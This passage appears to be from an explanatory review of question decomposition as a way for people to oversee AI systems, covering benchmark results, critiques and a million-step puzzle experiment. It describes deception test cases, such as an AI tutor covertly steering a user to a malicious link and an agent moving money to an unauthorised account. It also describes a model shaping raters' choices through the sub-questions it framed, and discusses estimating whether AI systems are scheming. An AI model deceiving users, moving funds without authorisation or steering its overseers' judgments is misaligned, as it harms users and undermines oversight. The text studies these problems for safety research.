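| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
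| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |

With sub-questions, accuracy was higher than for people working alone by 10 points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). Excluding the three deception sets, the total was 34 correct answers out of 105 for people alone and 36 with sub-questions.

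The gain on FACTS Search is the best evidence that splitting questions into sub-questions can help. FACTS Search questions often require several facts, each of which a person can find with a web search. On QuALITY, people answered almost none of the sub-questions, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's alone, so the gain there came from replacing people's answers with the model's rather than from dividing the work between them.

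On GPQA Diamond, the number of correct answers fell from six to one. Most of these problems required combining several kinds of expert knowledge, and the participants weren't experts. In some cases GPT-5-mini was at least 90% confident in every sub-answer and sent none to people, yet reached the wrong conclusion. The drop may also be exaggerated, because the correct option was always listed first. People working alone chose the first option much more often on this set than on others, so some of their correct answers may have come from that habit.

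The sub-questions sometimes left out the hard part. For some of the BIG-Bench logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but none of the sub-questions required solving the puzzle.

In the deception sets, GPT-5-mini left out the actual question, which was whether the assistant or agent was behaving suspiciously. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten sub-questions about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an AI agent had moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 sub-questions covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini answered all the sub-questions in both cases itself.

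All 17 final answers in the deception sets were wrong, although guessing yes or no would have got about half of them right. The paper's introduction reports a change of zero points on these sets, but its tables show that accuracy fell to zero. The recombined answers probably didn't address the question. Changing the confidence threshold would not have helped, because lowering it would have sent people even fewer sub-questions and raising it would have sent them more questions about gardening.

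### Keeping the main question in view

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues changed the instructions to prevent this. The model, now Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall goal first and explain how each sub-question served it. It could also split unresolved sub-questions again after seeing people's answers. On 106 SHADE-Arena records, groups of three raters were right 71.7% of the time with this help and about 61% without it. The study's overall results were only slightly better with sub-questions than without.

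Restating the goal may have fixed the worst fault, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. The two groups of raters took part in separate studies, without documented random assignment, so they may have differed in other ways. Across all the tasks, raters with sub-questions became more accurate where Gemini was right and less accurate where it was wrong. On the questions Gemini got wrong, groups answered 36.2% correctly without help and 21.8% with it, which is a serious loss if people are there to catch the model's mistakes.

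Sub-questions can push people towards an answer without stating it. In one task, raters chose the better of two replies to someone worried about the effect of streaming on art. All three unaided raters chose reply A, as had the person in the original conversation. The sub-questions from Gemini were which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and which was better overall. Gemini had already filled in B as the answer to both, and all three raters given this help chose B. The model influenced the decision by choosing what the raters considered, as a committee chair can by setting the agenda.

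Another case resembles path dependence. The question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer, and the expected answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. Three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, such as Ole Palsbo's birth in 1909, and each ended with a different wrong director. One had seen Refn's name in the first round but dropped it in the second. The raters never saw Gemini's own final answer, which was correct. The starting facts may not have caused the different answers, since the raters were also different people. A proper test would assign the starting facts at random.

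### Finding a good split

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, criticised the whole approach in a 2022 essay, *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. He compared amplification to an infinite bureaucracy in which every official has only a little time and passes the rest of the work to subordinates. Real bureaucracies often do badly even when their staff mean well, because coordinating many people is hard. He argued that a problem splits well only if its parts affect one another in a few simple ways. Such splits are rare, and finding one may require the understanding of the problem that the split was supposed to make unnecessary.

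Wentworth also cited an experiment in which Ought had programmers work on a problem in relay, each spending a few minutes on it and then leaving notes for the next. He considered the results poor. Defenders can reply that a relay of strangers is a harsh test. A model can practise its role many thousands of times, and its copies don't get tired or compete for promotion.

Christiano and colleagues had already accepted part of the objection, agreeing that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But their method splits a problem only to produce training examples, one level at a time, and the trained model can solve the problem in a different way. This answers the complaint about efficiency, but if the person's split leads to wrong answers, the model still learns them.

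### Pieces that still need judgment

Even a good split may leave pieces that people can't judge reliably. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which AI systems do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone then has to use all that research to estimate the probability that the new system is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. One sub-question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that estimate. Experts could disagree about that, and if they split the task further, they would still have to judge relevance at some point.

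Amplification, debate and similar schemes assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer to each final sub-question. When this assumption fails, splitting a question can still help if people judge the pieces more accurately than the whole, a possibility Bowkis and colleagues don't rule out. Whether people judge the pieces more accurately in safety research is an open question.

The second objection concerns how the pieces are combined. Suppose ten experiments look for scheming, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If the experiments fail independently, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if they all rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is at least 10%. Even if every judge assessed one experiment correctly, the final estimate could still be badly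 wrong, because the shared assumption affects how the results should be combined rather than the assessment of any single experiment.

The 100 claims about the number's factors pose the same difficulty. If Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true and someone multiplies the estimates as if they were independent, the chance that all are true comes to 37%. The correct figure is zero, since exactly one claim is false. A judge who sees only one range cannot correct this error.

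People could examine only a few of the most important experiments, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but they might then have to trust an AI system to choose the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on problems that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to see whether a method brings non-experts closer to the right answer. They also suggest testing whether AI systems can make accurate predictions about sets of connected events.

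### A million steps with right answers

Splitting works very well when every step has a definite right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

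The researchers made each move a separate task. A model received the current position, the previous move and a known strategy for the puzzle, and gave the next move. Several runs of the model voted on every move, and an answer won when it was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all the moves without error.

To see why voting was necessary, suppose that a model chooses the right move with probability *p*, that its errors are independent, and that every error produces the same wrong move. The chance that the wrong move is the first to lead by three votes is

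1 / [1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))³].

If the model is right 99% of the time, the voters choose a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, which gives them a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. If the model is right 99.8% of the time, the chance is 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero in both cases.

The errors in the experiment weren't fully independent, and a few moves took many more votes than the rest. To reduce this problem, the researchers discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model was confused. Voting still can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

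Each move depended on the earlier ones, since it started from the position they had left. But the position of 20 disks contains everything a model needs to know about the earlier moves, and it fits in a short message. The puzzle therefore has the kind of simple connection between parts that Wentworth considers rare. Its designers also knew in advance that the right moves would solve it. Ought's judges had neither advantage, because no short quotation could replace the rest of a review, and an argument whose steps all looked sound could still support a false claim.
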